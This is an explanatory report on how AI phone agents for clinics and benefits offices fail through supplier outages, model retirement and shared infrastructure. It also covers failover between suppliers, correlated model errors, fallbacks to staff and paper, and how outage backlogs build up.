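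An ordinary website can usually add servers in minutes, but Chen and colleagues found that adding capacity for AI models could take a long time. Engineers therefore often raised a configured limit first and added machines only when that wasn't enough. Demand can exceed capacity even after both steps. According to ICT Business, Claude's problems in early 2026 clustered around surges in demand, new model releases and instability as its coding and office tools grew. Disruptions can be brief, as on 10 November 2026, when two of Anthropic's models returned "overloaded" errors for four minutes.

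Suppliers set rate limits, which cap how many requests each customer can send, partly because one customer can slow the service for everyone else. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a single user's requests overloaded a service until engineers restricted that user. If an agent company serves 200 clinics through one account, and each clinic has ten callers on the line at eight in the morning, the company needs capacity for 2,000 simultaneous conversations. It may never have tested close to that load in the afternoon, and no clinic would know that the other 199 were using the same allowance.

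**Faulty updates.** Chen and colleagues attribute 24.5% of the serious incidents they analysed to configuration and 21.5% to bugs in code. In one incident, engineers set up far too few copies of a model during maintenance. In others, a new version no longer accepted a setting that another part of the system still sent. Reverting to the previous version is often the quickest fix, and engineers used it in 15% of cases. A clinic can't revert its supplier's update, and its agent may stop working even when nobody at the clinic has changed anything.

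**Expired credentials.** Programs identify themselves to one another with secret keys and certificates, many of which stop working on a fixed date. Chen and colleagues reproduce an alert that includes login failures caused by expired keys. An expired key can cut off a working model without any slowdown beforehand. Expired credentials are also the easiest of these failures to prevent, because the date is known in advance and someone only has to renew them in time.

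**Content filters.** Malfunctioning filters caused 3.8% of the serious incidents in the same study, and some of them blocked legitimate requests. This would rarely affect a booking line, but a crisis line would be much more exposed because its callers talk about suicide and violence, which these filters are meant to detect. Its operator should test the filter with realistic calls after every update, including updates intended to change something else.

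### Running the model in-house

A clinic group or benefits office could instead run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its service would then no longer be affected by a supplier's rate limits, other customers or unannounced updates. If the machine is on the premises, the model can keep working when the internet connection fails, although phone calls may still depend on it. Notebookcheck recommends a local model for when a provider is unreachable, but notes that models small enough for ordinary devices don't match the large cloud models. A small model may well be good enough to take a name and a callback number.

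An operator that ran the model itself would still face most of the failures in Microsoft's table. Timeouts, full memory, crashes and bad configuration happen to whoever runs the inference engine, and the operator would have to fix them. Microsoft has engineers on call and spare machines, while a clinic group may have one technician who works office hours. If the group's only server fails once a year and stays down for three days while a part arrives, availability is 99.2%, about the same as Anthropic's API in the 90 days to June 2026. A second server would prevent most of that downtime, but it could easily double the cost of the hardware and sit idle nearly all year.

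A middle course is to rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. The hosting company can still have outages and impose limits, but if it raises its prices or closes, the customer can run the same model elsewhere. That is impossible with a model that only one company offers. For a small organisation, renting seems the better option because it protects against permanent loss of the model without requiring staff to repair hardware outside working hours.

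### When the supplier withdraws

An outage ends when engineers repair the fault. If a supplier goes bankrupt, closes a product, retires a model, suspends an account or has to obey a government order, there may be nothing to repair, and the service stays down until the operator has replaced it. What matters then is how much notice the operator gets:

time without service = time needed to replace it − notice given

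If a supplier gives more notice of ending its service than a clinic needs to replace the agent, callers lose nothing. If the clinic gets no notice and needs 60 days to buy, connect and test a new agent, availability for that year can't be higher than 83.6%, however good the old supplier's uptime was. A staffed line or another fallback would reduce the harm in the meantime.

When a health company closes, its patients may keep their service if a buyer takes over, but they cannot count on that. Forward, an American primary care company that had built AI-equipped health booths, closed on 13 November 2024, the same day it told its patients, and cancelled their appointments. The British company Babylon Health, known for its AI symptom checker, collapsed in August 2023, but its NHS patients in London kept their practice because a buyer took over its UK business. Woebot Health discontinued its mental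 health chatbot on 30 June 2025 without going bankrupt.

If the agent company became insolvent, a clinic that had ported its phone number to the company could have particular difficulty, because it would have to recover the number as well as replace the agent.

Model retirement is more predictable and much more common. Anthropic's incident notices refer to Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 and to Fable 5.1 and 5.2 in November. A supplier may keep old versions running for a long time, but an agent that requests a retired model gets an error. Changing the model's name in the software takes a minute, but it can take weeks to check that the new model still recognises an urgent call, asks the clinic's own questions and transfers people when it should. An operator who skips those checks risks replacing an obvious error with mistakes that go unnoticed.

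A supplier can suspend an account without notice, perhaps because of a missed payment or a suspected breach of its rules. If the agent company holds the account, all its clients lose their agents at the same time. They might not find out why for a while, because the supplier's contract is with the agent company and the supplier's status page would show nothing wrong.

Governments can also interrupt supply. In February 2026, during a dispute over military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and allowed the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. Six months would be enough for many offices to replace a phone agent, but an order to stop at once leaves no time. On 26 August 2026 Anthropic reported 100% uptime over the previous 90 days for Claude for Government. That figure would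 not reflect the loss of service at an agency that had stopped using Claude under the order.

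## Does a second AI supplier protect callers?

A second AI supplier can spare callers most of the first supplier's outages, but it protects them much less than a simple calculation suggests. Both suppliers can go down for the same reason, and the software that switches between them can also fail. A second model also does little for callers whom both models misunderstand.

### The arithmetic of two suppliers

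Suppose an agent uses one language model with 99.5% availability, which means the model is down for 43.8 hours a year. If the agent company adds a second supplier's model with the same availability, calls fail only when both models are down.

If the two fail independently, the chance that both are down at any given moment is the product of the separate chances:

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes.

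The beta-factor model drops the assumption of independence. Engineers developed it in the 1970s to assess backup equipment in nuclear plants. It assumes that a fixed share of each part's downtime, called beta, has a common cause that stops all the parts together, and that the rest is independent. If beta is 10%, the calculation has three steps:

1. Shared downtime is 10% of 0.5%, which is 0.05% of the year, or 4.38 hours. Both models are down for all of it.
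2. Each model is also down separately for the other 0.45%. The chance that these separate failures coincide is 0.0045 × 0.0045, or about 0.00002, which adds 0.18 hours.
3. The total is 4.56 hours.

Callers would lose service for about 4.6 hours a year, about 21 times as long as with independent suppliers. That is still about 90% less than with one supplier.

The table extends the example. A gateway is the software that sends each request to one supplier or another.

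| Arrangement | Hours a year without a working model |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 43.8 |
| Two suppliers, fully independent | 0.2 |
| Two suppliers, 10% of downtime shared | 4.6 |
| Three suppliers, 10% shared | 4.4 |
| Two suppliers, 5% shared | 2.4 |
| Two suppliers, 10% shared, behind a gateway with 99.9% availability | 13.3 |

A third supplier prevents only 11 minutes of downtime a year, while halving the shared downtime prevents more than two hours. A gateway with 99.9% availability causes more downtime than the two suppliers failing at the same time. An agent company that already has two suppliers should therefore look for what its suppliers share, and make its gateway more reliable, before it pays for a third.

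The 10% is an assumption. Measuring it would require knowing what caused each outage at both suppliers, and suppliers often don't say. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester complains about this in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, arguing that customers can't judge how likely a joint failure is to recur if nobody has clearly established why the last one happened.

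### The outages of 3 September 2026

Dai was talking about a Thursday morning when Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed. In *Widespread AI outage underway*, Walker (2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

| Company | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | Services affected | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13:23 | 16:16 | Claude's website, API, Claude Code and Cowork | An infrastructure issue |
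| SpaceXAI | 13:30 | About 17:05 | Grok's website, apps and API, and Grok on X | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| OpenAI | 14:43 | 16:55 | ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool | A routing error |

Claude's errors began at 9:23 a.m. New York time. Anthropic announced 18 minutes later that it had found the cause, but the repair took until after noon. By 15:25 UTC, only two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still had problems, according to the company's notices as copied in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026).

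OpenAI told WIRED that its routing error made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable for some users, and that engineers had applied a fix by about 15:17 UTC. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports another period of errors after that. Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026) records that OpenAI closed the incident at 16:55.

SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", companies that rent its computers. It didn't name the partners or explain what had gone wrong in Memphis, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). One such partner is Anthropic, which rents the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for $1.25 billion a month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026).

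There is good reason to suspect that the Memphis outage brought down Claude. Anthropic rents computers in that city, the data centre's owner apologised to its tenants, and Claude's trouble began within minutes of Grok's. But Anthropic didn't confirm it and declined to comment to WIRED. SpaceXAI didn't specify which building failed, and SpaceX has two other campuses more than ten miles from Colossus 1. Anthropic also has computing capacity from Amazon and Google, so losing Memphis would not necessarily have stopped Claude.

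The case for including OpenAI is much weaker. ChatGPT's trouble began 80 minutes after Claude's, and OpenAI gave a specific explanation that didn't involve Memphis. Reporters also found no failure at a company that all three might use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outage that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google's service history showed no incident, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

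Coincidence is a plausible explanation for the overlapping outages on 3 September. Over the 90 days to 4 September, ChatGPT's uptime was 99.64% and claude.ai's was 99.4%. If their failures were independent and equally likely at any hour, both would be down together for about three minutes in that period. But Chu and colleagues found, in older data, that incidents at both companies cluster in American working hours. If all the failures fell within a 40-hour week, the expected overlap would rise to about 12 minutes in 90 days, or 48 minutes a year. Because outages last much longer than 12 minutes, most quarters would have no overlap, and about once a year there would be one of 40 minutes or more. The uptime figures include 3 September, which somewhat inflates these estimates. A chance failure of all three companies would be far rarer, but if a problem in Memphis stopped both Grok and Claude,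 only ChatGPT's failure needs a separate explanation.

For a clinic, the choice of backup would have mattered more than the cause of the outages. An agent that switched from Claude to Grok would have failed because both APIs were down. Switching to OpenAI's API might have kept it working, since OpenAI listed problems with ChatGPT and Codex but not with the API. However, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a notice from Duke University's IT office, warned more broadly about services that rely on OpenAI models, so this isn't certain.

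The clinic might not have needed a second supplier. At 13:50 UTC Anthropic published what it called an exhaustive list of affected models, which didn't include its smaller and cheaper models, Sonnet and Haiku. WIRED noted brief trouble with Sonnet 5 shortly after 16:00. An agent that could fall back on Haiku for simple tasks may have kept answering all morning. A smaller model at the same supplier is a cheap first backup, though it won't help if the supplier's whole API fails.

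A second supplier is more clearly useful when the first withdraws a model. Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). An agent that ran only on Fable 5 needed another model that day, and a company that had already tested one could switch immediately.

### Can one outage overload the next service?

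In the September outages, ChatGPT failed after Claude and Grok. OpenAI blamed a routing error, but some people on X suggested that Claude's and Grok's users had rushed to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. The timing fits that explanation, but nobody has published traffic figures that show a rush.

One supplier's failure can still overload another. Suppose two suppliers each handle 100 requests a second and each has capacity for 130. If one fails and a third of its requests move to the other, the second supplier receives about 133 a second and starts to fail too. OpenAI has had a similar failure within its own network. According to OpenAI, a configuration change sent far more of ChatGPT's web traffic than intended to a small part of its capacity, and the overload kept some users out for about 40 minutes.

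Some evidence suggests that users switch to other AI companies during an outage. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* reported that while ChatGPT was down in June 2024, the AI search service Perplexity told visitors it was over capacity because of a surge in requests. Claude's website also failed that morning, with a different error. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* describes rivals gaining activity during another ChatGPT outage but gives no figures. These reports don't show how many users would switch today, when suppliers have far more capacity and users.

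Automatic switching could make overload more likely. Gateways can move all their traffic within seconds, while people take a few minutes to give up on one chatbot and open another. The beta-factor model omits this effect because it treats failures without a common cause as independent, even if one supplier's failure sends a surge of requests to the other. An agent company can partly protect itself by paying its backup supplier to reserve capacity.

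### Parts that both suppliers share

An agent with two suppliers still depends on the systems between the caller and the models, and both suppliers may depend on the same company. Two outages in late 2025 exposed several of these shared dependencies.

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with a defect in the software that manages DNS, the internet's address book, for a database called DynamoDB. Other programs could no longer find the database. The failure spread to most AWS services in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region (InfoQ, 2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives a duration of about 14 and a half hours. In New York, the outage ran from 2:48 a.m. to 5:20 p.m. on Monday, which covered a clinic's whole working day.

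If an agent's own software ran only in that region, two working language models elsewhere could not have kept it running. New AWS servers in the region also failed to launch, which would have hindered anyone trying to rebuild there. Some callers to organisations that used Amazon Connect, AWS's call-centre software, got busy tones, error messages or silence. Heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that Signal, a messaging app with no connection to Amazon's own products, was also disrupted for hours.

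A Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025 affected both ChatGPT's and Claude's websites, which makes it a much clearer example of common-cause failure than the events of 3 September. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* explains that a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used by the company's bot-detection software. The file exceeded a built-in limit, and the software crashed across Cloudflare's network. The trouble began at 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was back to normal by 17:06. Many Cloudflare customers couldn't log in to change their settings during the outage, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare tool that had also stopped working.

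AI suppliers have had more trouble with networks and identity services in 2026. On 23 July, a maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers cut traffic to and from a whole region. Service recovered after about three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic attack protection then caused a second disruption that lasted until 14:26 Pacific time (OpenAI, 2026). Four days earlier, cloud maintenance took offline a database copy that OpenAI's internal identity service needed, and some users couldn't load their conversations (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's customers could not see either dependency in advance.

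The clinic's phone carrier is easier to identify, and a second model doesn't help if the carrier fails.

| Shared part | What happens to the call | How to reduce the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | The agent's own software stops | Keep a copy already running in another region |
| Network service | Requests don't reach the models | Set up a second network route that avoids the provider |
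| Identity service | The agent can't sign in to the patient records | Let it take messages without signing in |
| Phone carrier | The call never reaches the agent | Publish a second number with another carrier |

A small clinic may reasonably decide that it can't afford all of these measures. It can at least ask its agent company which clouds, network providers and carriers the company and the two model suppliers use. AWS makes this easier than most companies by promising public summaries of its major failures and keeping them online for at least five years. A clinic still can't identify every shared part, which is one reason to keep a staffed route.

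### Switching during a call

Failover begins when the gateway decides that a supplier has failed. The gateway can detect an error quickly, but if the supplier returns nothing, the gateway has to wait for a set time before it gives up, and the caller hears silence. A ten-second limit would lose many callers, but a two-second limit would cause needless switches. In the hospital receptionist tutorial, one model took 4.3 seconds to start although nothing was wrong with it.

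The gateway may then retry the same supplier, since many errors are brief. If every agent retries after the same fixed delay, they all hit the supplier at the same moment repeatedly, which engineers call a retry storm. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), a catalogue of gateway failures, reports tests in which 100 agents retrying on the same schedule turned a momentary error into permanent failure for 25% of their requests.

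The usual remedy is exponential backoff with jitter, which means that each wait is about twice as long as the last and includes a random amount of time. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, a test of failover between suppliers, used this rule:

wait = the smaller of 30 seconds and (2ᵃ + a random time of up to 1 second)

Here *a* is 0 for the first wait and rises by 1 with each later wait. The first four waits last 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 4 to 5 and 8 to 9 seconds. These delays suit a program that can work in the background, but together they would leave a caller in silence for at least 15 seconds. On a phone line, the gateway should probably retry at most once before it switches.

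After a certain number of failures, a circuit breaker stops the gateway from sending requests to the failing supplier and routes every call straight to the backup. After a set time, the gateway sends a trial request, and if that succeeds, it starts using the original supplier again. Without a circuit breaker, every caller during a three-hour outage would have to wait for a request to the original supplier to fail before reaching the backup.

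The backup also needs enough capacity. While developing their test, Pandey and Singh used a free tier of Google's Gemini, limited to 15 requests a minute, as a backup. They sent it 100 conversations at once, each retrying every two seconds, which could amount to 3,000 attempts a minute. The proxy forwarding the requests eventually crashed. Longer, randomised waits between retries stopped the crashes, but a backup with that limit would still need almost seven minutes to give each of the 100 callers one reply.

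A gateway can also turn a supplier's brief failure into a lasting one. *Failure Atlas* describes a bug in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, which counted the requests in progress but didn't always subtract those that ended in a supplier's error. After enough errors the count reached its limit, and the gateway then rejected every new request on the affected account, even though none was running. The catalogue has only five entries, so it can't show how common such faults are. The bug is still a reason to test gateways during simulated outages, because code that handles supplier failures rarely runs otherwise.

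### Does the new model know what the caller has said?

Suppose a patient has given her name, date of birth and symptoms when the first model fails. If the backup receives only her last sentence, she has to start again.

*ContinuityBench* measures how often the backup keeps the context. Pandey and Singh wrote 150 artificial text conversations in which the user mentions a fact at the start, such as a preference for Thai food, and asks about it at the end. They forced the main model, GPT-4o mini, to fail at that question and sent the whole conversation to the backup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over five runs of the set, the backup recalled the fact in 744 of 750 failovers (99.2%). In the other six, it had the full conversation but left out a detail, such as the day in a date.

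The paper compares this with a system that kept the context in none of the 750 failovers, because it is designed to discard everything except the user's last message. Pandey and Singh call that system the industry standard, but they describe LiteLLM and Portkey, another gateway, as resending the same request to the backup. If the agent includes the whole conversation in every request, as is normal with OpenAI's format, these gateways would pass it on, so that result doesn't apply to every gateway. Pandey and Singh also work for Metriqual, which sells the kind of system they tested, so they have a commercial interest in showing a large gap.

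The 99.2% is believable because passing the conversation along is simple and models can easily find one fact in a short text. It is less precise than 750 trials would suggest, since the same 150 conversations were run five times with randomness set to zero. The models are now old, and newer ones would probably do at least as well.

Speed is a bigger concern for phone lines. Half of the replies after a failover took more than about 4.5 seconds, and 5% took more than 17.6 seconds. A caller could easily hang up before hearing a reply that counts as a success in the benchmark. These times come mostly from the suppliers' APIs under a load of 100 simultaneous conversations. Today's voice models may well be faster, but the paper didn't test speech.

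An earlier version of the test system worked almost perfectly with five conversations at a time, but with 100 it kept the context only about 28% of the time. The conversations shared one store in memory and overwrote each other, so the backup received pieces of other people's conversations. In a clinic, one patient might hear another's details. The system returned no errors, and Pandey and Singh noticed only because they were checking the content of the replies. Because such a fault may barely show with a few conversations, a clinic's supplier should test failover at the load of the clinic's busiest hour.

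The benchmark doesn't cover actions either. If the first model books an appointment and then fails before confirming it, the backup may book a second one. The agent's software can prevent this by giving each booking request a unique number, so the calendar ignores a repeat.

### Do different models fail the same callers?

Failover helps when a model stops responding. If the model responds but misunderstands the caller, nothing triggers the gateway to switch, and even if it did switch, the backup might misunderstand her too.

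Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, though software engineers once hoped their mistakes would be separate. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities independently write 27 programs from the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem. They ran each program on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as independence would predict. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on them. The result is evidence against calculating the chance of a joint failure by multiplying individual failure rates, but it doesn't show that backups are useless, because joint failures were still rare, at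 about one case in 800.

Language models have more in common than those students' programs, since their developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

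Both studies used mainly written tests, so they don't show how often two phone agents fail the same caller. Older research on speech recognition gives more direct evidence. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems did worse for Black speakers. A clinic could not have removed the gap by switching among those five suppliers, though recognition has improved a great deal since then.

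Suppose each of two models fails 50 of a clinic's 1,000 callers. If their failures were independent, both would fail only two or three callers. But if the backup also failed 30 of the 50 callers whom the main model failed, a second supplier could help at most 20 people, and only if the agent detected that it had misunderstood them.

A clinic can test whether a backup model would help its callers. With patients' permission, its agent company could replay recordings of failed calls to the backup, using the backup's own speech recognition, and count how many it handles correctly. If the backup fails most of them, a quick transfer to a person would help those callers more than another model would.

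## What should still work when the AI does not?

When neither the main model nor its backup can help, a clinic can still sort calls with a keypad menu, take messages, put staff on the phones or see people at the front desk. The clinic has to decide the order of these steps in advance for its service to degrade gracefully. Without a plan, one fault can cut off its phone service entirely.

### From full agent to paper

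The triggers in this table are examples. A crisis line would need much faster ones than a library.

| Step | What callers keep | What they lose | When to switch to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | Conversation, bookings, transfers | Nothing | Normal service |
| Simpler or local model | Common requests, transfers | Help with complicated requests, perhaps some languages | Three errors or long silences in a row |
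| Fixed menu ("press 1 for appointments") | Sorting by type of request | Anything the menu doesn't list | Both models or speech recognition fail |
| Message with callback | A record of the request | An immediate answer | The wait for staff passes ten minutes |
| Staffed line | Human judgement | Speed when many people call | At once for urgent calls, otherwise as staff become free |
| Walk-in desk and paper | Face-to-face help without phones or computers | Access for people who can't travel | The phones or the records system fail |

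The steps run from the most technology to the least, but not every caller should go through them in that order. Someone with chest pain needs a person straight away, even if the menu works. Messages come before the staffed line because staff can't talk to everyone at once, and most people would rather wait for a callback than stay on hold.

AWS recommends a similar order for the tools AI agents use: the main tool, a second one, a reduced mode and finally a human. It advises builders to keep that order in one shared list so it stays current when the tools change.

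Taking messages also helps when only the calendar is offline. The agent can store booking requests and enter them later, so the calendar is no longer a hard dependency (the call fails without it) but a soft one. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* describes the same method for databases. The agent must tell the patient that her appointment is requested but not yet booked, and somebody has to work through the requests that day. People without a reliable phone number need another option.

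A reduced mode can be very simple. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its main system for 90 minutes one night. Staff used a separate emergency program to issue 22 prescriptions and test orders, which took 19 minutes on average to complete. The hospital had chosen a quiet hour and warned every department, so an unplanned failure on a Monday morning would be a much harder test.

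Paper backups work only if someone prepares them beforehand. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a US government guide to electronic health records, recommends keeping enough paper forms in each patient care area to last at least eight hours. A clinic should also print the next day's appointments every evening. When a cyber-attack led the Irish health service to switch off its computers in May 2021, staff couldn't see who was due to come in. *A resilient workforce* (Moore, Khurshid and colleagues, 2023) reports that they had to post public notices asking patients to phone before their appointments.

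### Where to put the switch

The switch to a fallback has to run outside the agent, since a crashed agent can't transfer its callers. A clinic's phone network can ring the reception desk when the agent doesn't pick up, but this won't help if the agent picks up and then says nothing. To catch that failure, the clinic needs a separate program that makes a test call every few minutes, checks that a test booking appears in the calendar, and diverts the phones after two failures.

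A person should be able to make the switch too, without using the systems that may have failed. ONC advises hospitals not to rely on email, websites or internet phones to announce a records outage if these run on the same infrastructure as the records, and suggests a call tree using mobile phones. The Irish health service lost its email and networked phone lines along with its records, so staff turned to personal phones, WhatsApp and new Gmail accounts.

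People can also lose time finding out what has broken. An abstract in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019) describes an eight-hour outage in a London intensive care unit where staff had a plan for moving to paper. But the network had failed only in places, and staff took longer to work out whether the network or the main server was at fault. Brooker (2019), an engineer who writes about large computer systems, notes that such faults are surprisingly hard to tell apart and that systems often waver before they fail completely. A clinic should therefore switch to its backup when callers aren't getting help, and look for the cause afterwards.

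ONC wants a written policy on when to declare an outage and who is in charge during it. ONC also suggests that hospitals start up a backup site within two hours of the main system going down. For a phone line, ten minutes would be a more sensible limit.

A failing system can recover briefly and then fail again, so the clinic shouldn't send every call back to the agent at the first sign of recovery. It could start with one call in ten and add more if those go well.

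### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it lets people through when one of its checks stops working, and fails closed if it keeps them out. An electric lock that releases in a power cut fails open, which helps people escape a fire but also lets burglars in. An AI agent that controls access to a service relies on several checks, and its operator has to decide whether each one should fail open or closed.

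Suppose a benefits office's system for verifying callers' identities is down. If the agent fails open and serves callers unverified, a stranger could redirect a claimant's payments to another bank account. If it fails closed and refuses every request, the claimant can't even report a missing payment. The office can avoid both problems by choosing which requests require verification. The agent should refuse to read out records or change bank details, but it can still give general information, take a message and note the date of a new claim. ONC similarly recommends that hospitals register new patients under temporary numbers during an outage and match them to permanent records later.

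If the software that judges urgency fails just after a patient has mentioned chest pain, the call should go to a nurse, or the patient should hear an instruction to ring the emergency number, because a missed heart attack can be fatal and a false alarm takes up a few minutes. But a nurse who spends six minutes on each call can take only ten an hour, so if the agent sent her 100 callers an hour, the urgent ones would wait among the rest. A recorded message at the start of every call, listing the symptoms that need an ambulance, would do some of the sorting without AI.

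Sometimes stopping and carrying on without the system are both unsafe. When the Irish cyber-attack stopped radiotherapy, staff couldn't even identify the patients to tell them not to come. For some very high-dose treatments, clinicians reconstructed the plans from memory and went ahead. One told Moore and colleagues that they still woke at four in the morning "in a cold sweat about what we did". Some staff now always keep a copy of the patient's chart, which would have spared them that choice.

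### How long does it take to catch up?

Suppose an office gets 100 calls an hour. The AI agent resolves 60 and passes 40 to the office's six staff. Each of them can take ten calls an hour, so together they can handle 60.

If the agent fails for three hours, all the calls go to staff:

1. The queue grows by 100 − 60 = 40 callers an hour.
2. After three hours, 120 callers are waiting.
3. Once the agent recovers, staff get 40 new calls an hour again, which leaves them time for 20 callers from the backlog.
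4. Clearing the backlog takes 120 ÷ 20 = 6 hours.

A three-hour outage therefore disrupts the office for nine hours. If it began at 9 a.m., the agent would be back at noon, but staff wouldn't catch up until 6 p.m. An office that closed at 5 p.m. would still have 20 people waiting.

This calculation assumes that calls arrive evenly, nobody hangs up, nobody calls twice and staff handle the whole backlog. Many people would hang up, since someone who joined the queue just before noon would wait two hours. That would shrink the queue without helping them, and some would call again. The last assumption makes a big difference, because if the agent took back the waiting callers and resolved its usual 60%, staff would have 48 left and could clear them in 2.4 hours.

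The number of staff matters even more:

| Staff | Share of their time on calls on a normal day | Callers waiting after a three-hour outage | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0 | None |
| 7 | 57% | 90 | 3 hours |
| 6 | 67% | 120 | 6 hours |
| 5 | 80% | 150 | 15 hours |
| 4 | 100% | 180 | Never, without extra help |

Cutting staff from six to five adds 30 people to the queue, but it makes the recovery nine hours longer. On a normal day, the same cut would seem to make almost no difference, because five people can comfortably take 40 calls an hour.

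### What happened when hospitals lost their records

Hospitals have more experience with such outages than phone line operators do, because patients keep arriving when the electronic records fail. In a 2018 analysis, Larsen and colleagues searched about 80,000 safety reports and found 76 that explicitly described an incident during such downtime. According to Davis's *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*, the reports cover three years at a large US health system and include planned shutdowns. About half concerned laboratory tests. In 46% of the incidents, staff either had no downtime procedure or didn't follow it, and they successfully carried one out in only 28%. Procedures probably work more often than that, since staff have little reason to file a safety report when everything goes well.

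*Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2019) examines a 2016 ransomware attack that shut down every system at a 300-bed US hospital for about 48 hours, with another 48 hours of partial service. Laboratory tests took 20 minutes longer on average, an increase of 62%. These figures exclude the time needed to get results to doctors, which staff rarely recorded. Interviews with 17 employees suggest the real delays lasted several hours.

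The laboratory could process about 6,000 tests an hour, and normally only 15% of them needed a person. Without the network, every step needed a person, and the laboratory could not have hired enough people to keep up. Doctors kept ordering the full range of tests, many of them unaware of the problem. Laboratory staff coped partly by checking the printed results for critical ones and reporting those first. In Ireland, staff postponed appointments for low-risk patients. A phone line can reduce demand in a similar way by playing a recording that tells callers about the outage and asks those who can wait until the next day to leave a message.

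Some outages have smaller effects. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* found that staff workload rose substantially but crowding didn't rise consistently. A study cited in *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* found that surgical patients exposed to downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards. Moore and colleagues heard that the Irish attack had a "negligible" effect on services that still used paper.

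All these hospitals still had their doctors and nurses in the building, but an office that has replaced most of its phone staff with an agent would have few people left to answer calls if the agent failed.

### How a fallback wears away

Staff cuts are the most visible cause. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a voice bot that sorted incoming calls had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to IT Pro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI*. If each call took six minutes, 2,000 calls would occupy only five or six full-time staff. Each would have to take about 50 minutes of paid time to account for all 45 jobs, though the bank may have counted other savings.

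The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) reports that in August the bank admitted an error and let the staff keep their jobs, move to others or leave voluntarily. The bank could reverse the decision easily because it hadn't yet let the staff go.

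Skills can fade even where the staff remain. Many Irish health workers had never kept records on paper, and more experienced colleagues had to teach them during the crisis. Nurses at the US hospitals had no formal downtime training and relied on senior colleagues who remembered working without electronic records, which overloaded those colleagues. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a survey that found surgical trainees had similar trouble after another ransomware attack.

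Whether AI itself erodes skill is less clear, and the best evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one study in which doctors' unassisted detection of adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. Sánchez treats this as a warning sign rather than proof. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after AI use and found no significant loss of skill, though with so few doctors a small loss could have gone undetected. For customer service, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, leaves open whether workers lose skill in the long run.

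Phone staff may well lose more skill than those doctors did, because a doctor who uses AI still performs every colonoscopy, while phone staff stop taking the calls that the AI agent resolves. In the example office, 60 of every 100 calls during an outage would be a kind that staff now rarely handle. If each of those took nine minutes instead of six, the six staff could take only 46 calls an hour, and after three hours about 160 people would be waiting instead of 120.

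Procedures decay as well. Staff at the US hospitals described colleagues who knew half of a downtime procedure and made up the rest, and some departments kept outdated versions alongside the current one. Software fallbacks have the same weakness. The AWS article *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019) says that Amazon almost never uses them. It explains that a bug in code that rarely runs can go unnoticed for years and then make an outage worse, when the programmers who wrote the code have forgotten how it works.

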